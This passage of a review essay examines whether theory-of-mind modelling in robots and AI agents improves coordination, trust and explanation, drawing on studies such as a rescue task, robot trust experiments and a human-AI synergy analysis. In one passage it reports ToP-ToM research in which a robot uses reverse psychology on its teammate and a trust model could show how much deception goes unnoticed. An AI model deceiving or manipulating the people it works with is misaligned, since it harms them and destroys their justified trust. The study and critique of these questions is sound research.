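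People may do the same with a partner. In Yoshida, Dolan and Friston's *Game Theory of Mind* (2008), six people each played 40 rounds of a hunting game with a computer. A player could catch a rabbit alone for 10 points, but catching a stag took both hunters and earned each 20. One computer partner mostly went for rabbits, while the other, which followed a deeper strategy, went for the stag. The players' choices better matched a model in which they inferred their partner's depth of reasoning and adjusted their own than a model in which their depth was fixed.

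Six people is a very small sample, and the model's estimate that they could reason as deep as level 6 is hard to take literally, because the strategies from level 4 up were almost identical in a simpler version of the game. Still, if people do adjust their depth to their partner's, a machine that also adjusts could make coordination harder. Two copies of Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent kept clashing because both adjusted, and Nikolaidis and colleagues' table-carrying robot got into a similar loop with people when both kept switching direction. A machine that stayed at one depth might be easier to work with. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesises that language models already stay at one depth in repeated games.

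Language models can reason deeply enough for these games. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models trained to reason step by step often showed deeper strategic reasoning than human subjects. Working out how a particular partner thinks is harder for a machine.

### A rescue task with human partners

In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025) tested whether people and machines coordinate better when they reason about each other at complementary depths. In their task, a medic and a firefighter try to save as many people as possible from a burning building. On each of 90 trials, each chooses one of two rooms, which differ in size, distance from the entrance and how fiercely they are burning. Larger rooms contain more victims.

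Suppose both rooms have a fire of intensity 8 and are 100 units from the entrance. Under the game's formulas, the medic can rescue 20 people alone and the firefighter 27, so they save 47 if they split up. If they choose the same room, the firefighter holds back the fire and the medic can rescue 52, which brings the total to 79. They should therefore go together if each room contains 100 victims, but split up if each contains only 40.

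A third of the trials rewarded going together and a third rewarded splitting up. In the remaining third, each player had one room that was better whatever the other player did, so the players didn't need to coordinate.

The software agents learned from experience in a way that imitates human memory. They estimated the value of a choice $a$ by averaging past outcomes:

$$V(a) = \sum_i P_i u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the outcome of an earlier choice, and $P_i$ is its weight, which is larger if the memory is recent, frequent or similar to the current situation. With the default settings, a memory from the previous trial has about 50 times the weight of an equally similar one from 16 trials ago.

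The level-1 agent learned which rooms gave rewards and ignored its partner. The level-2 agent assumed its partner was a level-1 agent, predicted which room the partner would choose, and chose its own room accordingly. Seow and colleagues count random choice as level 0, so their levels are one higher than Mu and colleagues' depths. Their level-2 agent has first-order ToM in the terms used here, because it predicts what its partner will do from what the partner has learned but doesn't consider what the partner thinks of it.

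In simulations, a level-1 agent paired with a level-2 agent did best. The advantage was clearest when the two had to split up, smaller when they had to go together, and absent when one room was better for both.

Seow and colleagues then recruited 240 people online and kept 194 after excluding those who failed attention checks or gave nonsensical answers. Each person played with one of four partners. The payoffs below run from 0 for the worst possible result on a trial to 1 for the best.

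| Partner | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.54 |
| Level 1 | 0.65 |
| Level 2 | 0.64 |
| Optimal | 0.86 |

The level-2 agent didn't give teams the predicted advantage. After adjusting for trial type and practice, teams with the level-2 agent scored 0.009 lower than teams with the level-1 agent (standard error 0.008). Taken at face value, this result rules out all but a tiny benefit. But the analysis treated the 17,460 trials as independent, even though each person contributed 90, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

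People did much better with the optimal partner, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Some of that gap may be because the optimal partner already knew the payoffs, which the other agents had to learn.

### Why the advantage disappeared

The level-2 agent's model of its partner wasn't very accurate. Even at the end of the experiment, the model with default settings matched people's choices only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between two rooms. Seow and colleagues suggest that the agent therefore often failed to choose the room that complemented its partner's choice.

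The average may also make the model look more useful than it was. People's choices are probably easiest to predict on trials where one room is clearly better, but the agent doesn't need a prediction then because it should choose that room anyway. If the model were right on 85% of those trials and 55% of the others, its overall accuracy would be 65%, but it would do little better than guessing when coordination mattered.

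When Seow and colleagues fitted the model's settings to each person, the model matched 80% of choices by the fifth of 30 blocks. They fitted the settings after the experiment, using the same choices the model then had to match. An agent meeting someone new wouldn't have those choices and would have to learn the person's settings while working with them.

They then replayed people's recorded choices with the fitted model inside the level-2 agent. It did better on the trials that required splitting up, and the improvement grew with practice. This supports the explanation that poor predictions were the problem. But the recorded choices couldn't change in response to the new agent, as Seow and colleagues point out. Real people learn from their payoffs, which depend on their partner's choices.

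Seow and colleagues hid the partner's choices from participants so that people would reason at level 1 at most, as the level-2 agent assumed. These conditions favoured the deeper agent, which makes the null result more striking in one way. In Zhang and colleagues' burger game, people could watch the agent and may have made up for its missing ToM module. Participants in the rescue task couldn't compensate in this way, yet the model of the partner still brought no measurable benefit.

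But the same decision makes the task less like teamwork, where people usually see where their partner is going and adjust. Participants also had little financial reason to coordinate, since their bonus depended only on the trials where one room was better for both. Seow and colleagues also suggest that some participants may have tried to anticipate their partner without seeing its choices. The agent's assumption about their level would then have been wrong.

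### A second-order learner with human teachers

The card-teaching study by Callaghan and colleagues is more direct evidence about second-order ToM. Thirty people each taught three versions of the virtual learner in person. When a teacher was mistaken, the second-order version made an extra remark, for example that she seemed to want it to know the rule was about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill.

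To make the comparison fair, Callaghan and colleagues had the other two versions make two remarks as well. One made them when the second-order model would have, but both were ordinary statements of its own confidence. The other made them at random times. After a pair of remarks, people chose more informative cards with the second-order learner than with either of the others, so what the learner said mattered. Timing mattered too, since after single remarks people taught less informatively with the version that spoke at random times.

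The effect on the final result was much weaker. With the second-order learner, people placed fewer cards before finishing than with the version that matched its timing ($p = 0.044$), but the overall comparison of all three versions wasn't significant ($p = 0.082$). Sessions with the second-order learner took about as long, and people were no more confident that it had understood, but they rated its feedback as more useful.

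Callaghan and colleagues think the task was too simple to show a larger benefit. Many participants said the learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart. The study also didn't include a learner that always named the most likely alternative it hadn't yet ruled out. Such a learner could say "it could still be fill" using only its own knowledge, and people might have taught it just as well.

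### Have accurate higher-order models had a fair test?

Supporters of higher-order ToM can rightly reply that nobody has yet tested an accurate, adaptive higher-order model with people on a task where depth matters. Mu and colleagues tested an adaptive agent, but only with programs. Seow and colleagues tested an agent with people, but it used first-order ToM and predicted them poorly. Callaghan and colleagues tested a learner with second-order ToM with people, but on a task that the researchers considered too simple. The experiments with people therefore can't show that higher-order ToM is useless.

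They also give little reason to expect a large benefit from depth itself. Suppose that in the two-choice game, 40% of people act at depth 0, 40% at depth 1 and 20% at depth 2. An agent fixed at depth 1 succeeds with the first and last groups and averages 45 points out of 75. An agent fixed at depth 2 succeeds only with the middle group and averages 30. An adaptive agent and the agent that flips a coin would both score at least 70 if people kept to one depth. Both gain by getting out of a clash, which a person and a robot could usually do faster if one of them said "I'll take A".

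The case for second-order ToM is stronger when the machine must account for a person's false beliefs about it, as in the card game or when Ben takes the hallway robot's silence to mean that the way is clear. The number of levels of reasoning doesn't show whether an agent models such beliefs. A depth-2 agent in the two-choice game predicts only whether its partner will choose A or B, so its failures are weak evidence about whether a robot should model what Ben thinks it can see.

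Researchers could cheaply test the narrower claim that matching a partner's depth of reasoning helps. People would play the two-choice game, and then a harder task such as the symmetrical kitchen, with three agents: one that adapts its depth of reasoning, one with a fixed depth, and one that resolves clashes by choosing at random. They would see their partner's moves and earn money for coordinating. If the adaptive agent won only in the two-choice game, its advantage might not carry over to real work. If it also beat both other agents in the kitchen, researchers would have good reason to build agents that estimate how deeply people reason.

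## Trust, feeling understood and the human's model of the machine

People in Zhang and colleagues' burger kitchen felt slightly better understood when the agent's theory-of-mind (ToM) module was on, but their teams scored no higher. Mangalindan and colleagues' five participants trusted the robot a little more with its module. People rated Angelopoulos and colleagues' belief-tracking robot as more transparent, but the study didn't measure teamwork. Trust improves coordination only if people rely on the robot when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers often treat such ratings as a benefit in themselves, though, because people may ignore help from a robot they distrust.

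### Robots that only appear to understand people

In *When Would You Trust a Robot?*, Mou, Ruocco and colleagues (2021) tested whether people follow a robot's advice more readily after seeing it pass a false-belief test. Participants watched one of two videos in which Anne puts a cube under a green cup and leaves, and Sam then moves it under a blue cup. In one video, the robot Pepper correctly says that Anne will look under the green cup. In the other, it says she will look under the blue one. Both answers were scripted, so Pepper did not model Anne's beliefs.

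Each participant then chose between two prices for each of 16 everyday objects. Pepper disagreed with eight of the choices and asked whether the participant wanted to change them. People who had seen it pass the test changed their answer 45% of the time, compared with 31% for those who had seen it fail.

With only 29 people in the analysis, this difference ($t = 1.73$) is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which Mou and colleagues had assumed when they planned the sample size, gives a p-value of about 0.095. Self-reported trust was almost identical in the two groups. No group watched a neutral video, so the difference may have arisen because the failed test lowered trust in one robot, not because the passed test raised trust in the other.

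Pepper's advice also carried no information, because it disagreed about the same eight objects whichever price the participant had chosen. If one of the two prices was right and people picked it 60% of the time, 60% of Pepper's objections would be mistaken, and people who gave in to more of them would usually end up with more wrong prices. The extra trust couldn't have reflected Pepper's reliability, and Pepper's understanding of what Anne believes about a cube is no evidence that it knows what a cereal bowl costs.

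Ruocco and colleagues, largely the same group, reported in 2021 that ToM improved people's trust over a repeated game. Repeated play gives people a chance to learn how reliable a robot is, but increased trust alone doesn't show that they did.

Rossi, Andriella and colleagues also varied the robot's reliability in *Evaluating the Effect of Theory of Mind on People’s Trust*. At a fantasy festival in Barcelona, 123 people played a guessing game with a robot and another player, who was secretly an actor. The robot had to guess when a book had been published, and the actor always gave it a false hint. Only in the ToM versions did the robot remark that it had noticed the lie. It then gave the right date in half of all the versions and a wrong one in the other half. A hidden operator controlled the robot throughout, so its ToM was again only apparent.

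Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how reliable the robot was and how much faith they had in its ability to cope with new situations.

| Version of the robot | Reliability | Faith |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the lie, right date | 4.88 | 4.89 |
| Noticed the lie, wrong date | 3.75 | 3.89 |
| Didn't notice, right date | 4.50 | 3.88 |
| Didn't notice, wrong date | 2.59 | 3.07 |

People took the robot's errors into account. A wrong date lowered its reliability rating by about 1.5 points on average, while noticing the lie raised it by about 0.8. The faulty robot with ToM was rated less reliable on average than the flawless one without it (3.75 compared with 4.50), although Rossi and colleagues write the opposite. Still, people had about equal faith in the two robots. This may be partly reasonable, since spotting a liar is useful in a game with false hints, but the faulty robot had spotted the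 liar and still got the date wrong.

The difference in ratings didn't extend to what people did. In the last round, each participant chose between two dates, and the robot told everyone that their choice was wrong. About 76% changed their answer, with no significant difference between the versions. Rossi and colleagues report that 30% of participants changed an answer that had been correct. Some of those who had guessed correctly later said they felt deceived. Participants had nothing at stake, and Rossi and colleagues suggest that the novelty of talking to a robot may have led people to go along with it.

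The two experiments therefore found opposite patterns. In Mou and colleagues' study, displaying ToM seemed to affect how often people followed the robot but not how much they said they trusted it. At the festival, it affected what people said but not whether they followed the advice. Hellou and colleagues' Pepper, which actually tracked people's beliefs, gained no trust by correcting them. The eight people who accepted its correction saw it as more socially attuned than the 42 who refused did, but they may have accepted because they already had a better opinion of it.

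### When more trust makes a team worse

Suppose a person and a robot must choose between two options and they disagree, so exactly one of them is right. Let $q$ be the share of disagreements in which the robot is right. The person follows the robot with probability $a$ when it is right and $b$ when it is wrong. The team then chooses correctly with probability

$$q\,a + (1-q)(1-b)$$

If people can't tell good advice from bad, they follow both equally often, so $a$ and $b$ are equal. Raising both from 31% to 45%, as in the price game, helps if the robot is right in 80% of disagreements, because the team's accuracy in disagreements rises from 39% to 47%. But if the robot is right in only 30% of disagreements, the team's accuracy falls from 58% to 52%. Someone who follows good advice 80% of the time and bad advice 20% of the time will be right in 80% of disagreements with either robot. A team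 needs $a$ to be much higher than $b$, and an average trust rating doesn't measure that difference.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, show the problem in existing data from 1,621 people. An AI system advised them on judging the sentiment of texts or solving logic puzzles. It explained its advice, but they couldn't discuss it. People with the AI did better on average than people without it, almost entirely because they followed it when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without it. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have had by picking the better answer each time.

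*Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Romeo, McKenna and colleagues, 2022) reports an online study in which people worked with a robot to find a way through a maze. One version of the robot was neutral, one explained its reasoning in technical terms, and one mimicked ToM. The study found that the ToM version influenced people's decisions and made their trust more appropriate to what the robot could do.

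This is more useful than a general rise in trust. However, Hellou and colleagues summarise the same study as finding that people perceived ToM robots as more reliable. That is a different result, because people can see a robot as more reliable without getting better at knowing when to follow it. Hellou and colleagues also say that the study used a hidden operator. If the benefit is real, it came from how the robot communicated, and a designer might get it without modelling the user's mind.

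In *Theory of Mind and Trust in Human-Robot Navigation*, McKenna, Romeo and colleagues combine a navigation task with a psychological test of how well people take another's visual perspective. With both measures, researchers can test whether a robot's ToM matters less to people who are already good at working out what the robot can see.

A robot's competence may matter more than either. *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (2025) found that competence was a key determinant of trust, including whether people were willing to delegate a new task to the robot. This fits the festival results, where a wrong date lowered the robot's perceived reliability more than its apparent ToM raised it. Trust that follows competence is also more likely to help the team.

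A robot can raise its team's score with a trick that destroys its human teammate's trust once discovered. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) studied a game in which a person and a robot play together against another person. They found that a robot rewarded only for team performance may use reverse psychology on its teammate. For example, if the teammate does the opposite of the robot's suggestion 80% of the time, the robot can usually get them to go left by telling them to go right.

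Yu and colleagues' solution is a robot that uses ToM to infer whether its partner trusts it, including when that trust rests on a false belief. Its reward function balances winning against the risk of losing that trust, and they report that this policy was effective. Unlike the scripted robots, this one can change its behaviour based on its model of trust. But the model would be just as useful to a robot working out how much deception it could get away with, so whether the model protects the person depends on the reward function.

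### What people say about a robot's mind and how they treat it

Trust depends partly on what people think a robot understands, which they may not be able to report accurately. In *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) showed 155 online participants a video of a humanoid robot keeping track of a ball under one of two cups. Twice, a person deliberately distracted the robot and moved the ball. Participants then predicted whether the robot could find it.

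About 19% of viewers predicted that the robot could find the ball. Thellman and colleagues interpret this as implicitly attributing a second-order belief to the robot, which could find the ball if it realised that the person was trying to mislead it. But a viewer could also give this answer by thinking only of where the ball really was, as most three-year-olds do in the Sally-Anne task, or by assuming that the robot had sensors that didn't depend on where it was looking.

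Participants then played a game with a virtual version of the robot. Those who had predicted success played differently from the rest, but didn't rate the robot's second-order reasoning differently when asked about it directly. Seeing the robot find the ball changed what people said about its reasoning but not how they played.

Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and add that the players in the game divided up resources. People who thought the robot had seen through the trick were less willing to accept unfair offers from it. One possible reason is that an unfair offer seems more deliberate from a robot that understands people's intentions.

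The evidence for this link is limited. Only about 29 people predicted success, and they weren't assigned to that group at random, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how they negotiated. Still, the study is a good reason not to rely on questionnaires alone. Brooks and Szafir's method, which inferred people's expectations from how they moved a character past a virtual robot, would usefully complement them, because it measures the expectations people act on.

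According to Nääs and colleagues (2025), researchers know more about the mental capacities people attribute to robots than about those people want robots to have. They cite a 2017 study by Malle and Magar, in which people generally wanted robots to be logical and emotionless but capable of empathy. These preferences were the same for robots in homes, nursing and the military. In a 2023 survey, Thellman and colleagues asked about higher-order mental states, such as a robot's beliefs about what people intend. Such surveys can help designers predict which robots people will accept. But even a strong preference for robots that understand people's intentions wouldn't show that people work better with them.

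### Do people who model the AI get better results?

Riedl and Weidmann also studied people's own ToM by reanalysing data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

They estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with the AI, using a standard model from educational testing:

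$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and someone whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. People's ability alone and their ability with the AI had a correlation of only 0.34, so those who did best alone weren't always those who did best with the AI.

GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, although Llama alone answered only 39% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for people alone. The two models' scores differed by 32 points when they worked alone but by about six when they worked with a person, so people were evidently doing more than copying the chatbot's answers.

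A language model measured ToM by scoring each person's messages for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew and could do. People with higher scores did better with the AI, and the scores were more strongly associated with these results than with how well people did alone. The estimated difference between the two associations was 0.65 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.26. A narrower measure of ToM gave a difference of 1.53, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.57.

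Riedl and Weidmann conclude that ToM predicts how well people do with AI but not how well they do alone. The second finding is less certain, because the estimate for working alone was also positive, at 0.40, and its interval of −0.16 to 0.99 is compatible with either no association or a fairly large one. The link with AI results is modest, since ToM had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of people's ability to work with AI that their solo ability didn't predict, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

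The chatbot's replies were also better when a person's messages showed more ToM than usual for that person. A stable trait, such as long experience with AI, can't explain why the same person gets better replies on one question than on another. The result held after adjusting for message length and several measures of effort and writing quality.

But the content of the messages could explain the better results. Suppose Ana writes "the question refers to a graph you can't see, so here are the values". She has considered what the AI knows, but she has also given it the values. Another user who pasted them in out of habit would get an equally good reply. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge this problem and say their study can't establish that ToM caused the better results. ToM is also hard to judge from a message. When people rated a sample of 120 conversations, the reliability of a single rater was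 only 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people adapt to the AI but models don't yet adapt to people. They infer this because the benefit of the AI didn't depend on particular combinations of person and question, though it might have if both sides were adjusting. This evidence is indirect, and newer models may behave differently from the two in the study. Their suggestion does fit the burger kitchen, where many people adapted to the agent.

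### Making the machine easier to model

If much of the adjustment comes from people, making a machine easier for them to model may help as much as giving it a model of them. A robot has to infer what Ana will do, but it can often tell her what it will do. Suppose there are two jobs, and the robot's predictions of which one Ana will take are 65% accurate, about the same as the default model's in Seow and colleagues' rescue task. If the robot always takes the job it predicts she won't, they will clash 35% of the time. If it instead displays its choice, and Ana sees the display 90% of the time and takes the other job, but otherwise picks at random, they will clash 5% of the time.

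This calculation assumes that Ana doesn't mind which job she does and has time to look. Players in the burger kitchen were often too busy to look when the agent sent a message. No study here compares the two approaches directly. Riedl and Weidmann measured how well people modelled an AI, but not whether a clearer AI would have helped them.

A display also can't replace a record of what the person knows. In the oven example, Ana could understand the robot perfectly and still leave the house without knowing that the oven was on. Making the robot easier to model prevents people from misunderstanding it, but belief tracking can also catch mistakes about the world.

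A robot that appears to have theory of mind can be harder for people to model. People who see it pass a false-belief test may expect it to be good at unrelated things, such as pricing a cereal bowl. Thellman and de Graaf warn that people may expect more second-order reasoning than robots are capable of, and want robots to correct such expectations by explaining themselves.

Bauer and colleagues propose treating ToM in robots as a form of explanation and judging it by the standards of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' reasoning understandable. Their seven criteria include plausibility, or whether an explanation makes sense to people, and fidelity, or whether it matches how the system reached its decision. All eight studies they reviewed included some evaluation by people, which they counted as assessing plausibility, but none had checked fidelity.

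In Mou and colleagues' video, Pepper explains its correct answer by saying that Anne "did not see that you moved the cup". The explanation is plausible but scripted, so viewers cannot learn from it how Pepper would handle another situation. In the terms used above, a plausible explanation can raise $a$ and $b$ together, while a faithful one at least gives people a chance to notice that the robot has overlooked something.

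Fidelity is a good test of explanations, but it can't test ToM as a whole. A robot that silently hands David the apple he is looking for may have used ToM without explaining anything. It should be judged on whether it was right about what he wanted and whether its help saved him time.

A robot that explains itself may need a model of the listener. Thellman and de Graaf point out that people don't want a complete list of a robot's beliefs and goals, and that "why did you do that?" often means "why didn't you do something else?" If a robot fetches a glass and Ana asks why, she may be wondering why it didn't bring the mug. "The mug is dirty" answers her question, while "you wanted a drink" doesn't. To choose between these answers, the robot needs to know what she expected it to do, which requires a first-order model of her.

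Thellman and de Graaf also argue that robots trained by reinforcement learning may be unable to correct people's mistakes about the robots' second-order beliefs. They base this partly on Arslan and colleagues' work on how children learn to pass second-order tests. That work is weak support, because the method that trains a robot to act needn't be the one that produces its explanations. For example, a designer could have the robot say that it can't tell when somebody is trying to trick it.

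Bauer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yuan and colleagues as evidence that a robot's explanations may fail to improve people's understanding or decisions. They also cite a study from the same year by Kerzel and colleagues, in which explanations at several levels of detail did improve understanding. In Riedl and Weidmann's larger dataset, the AI explained its advice, but people still did worse whenever the advice was wrong. When people have to decide whether to follow a robot, a warning that its view is blocked may be more useful than a good argument for wrong advice.
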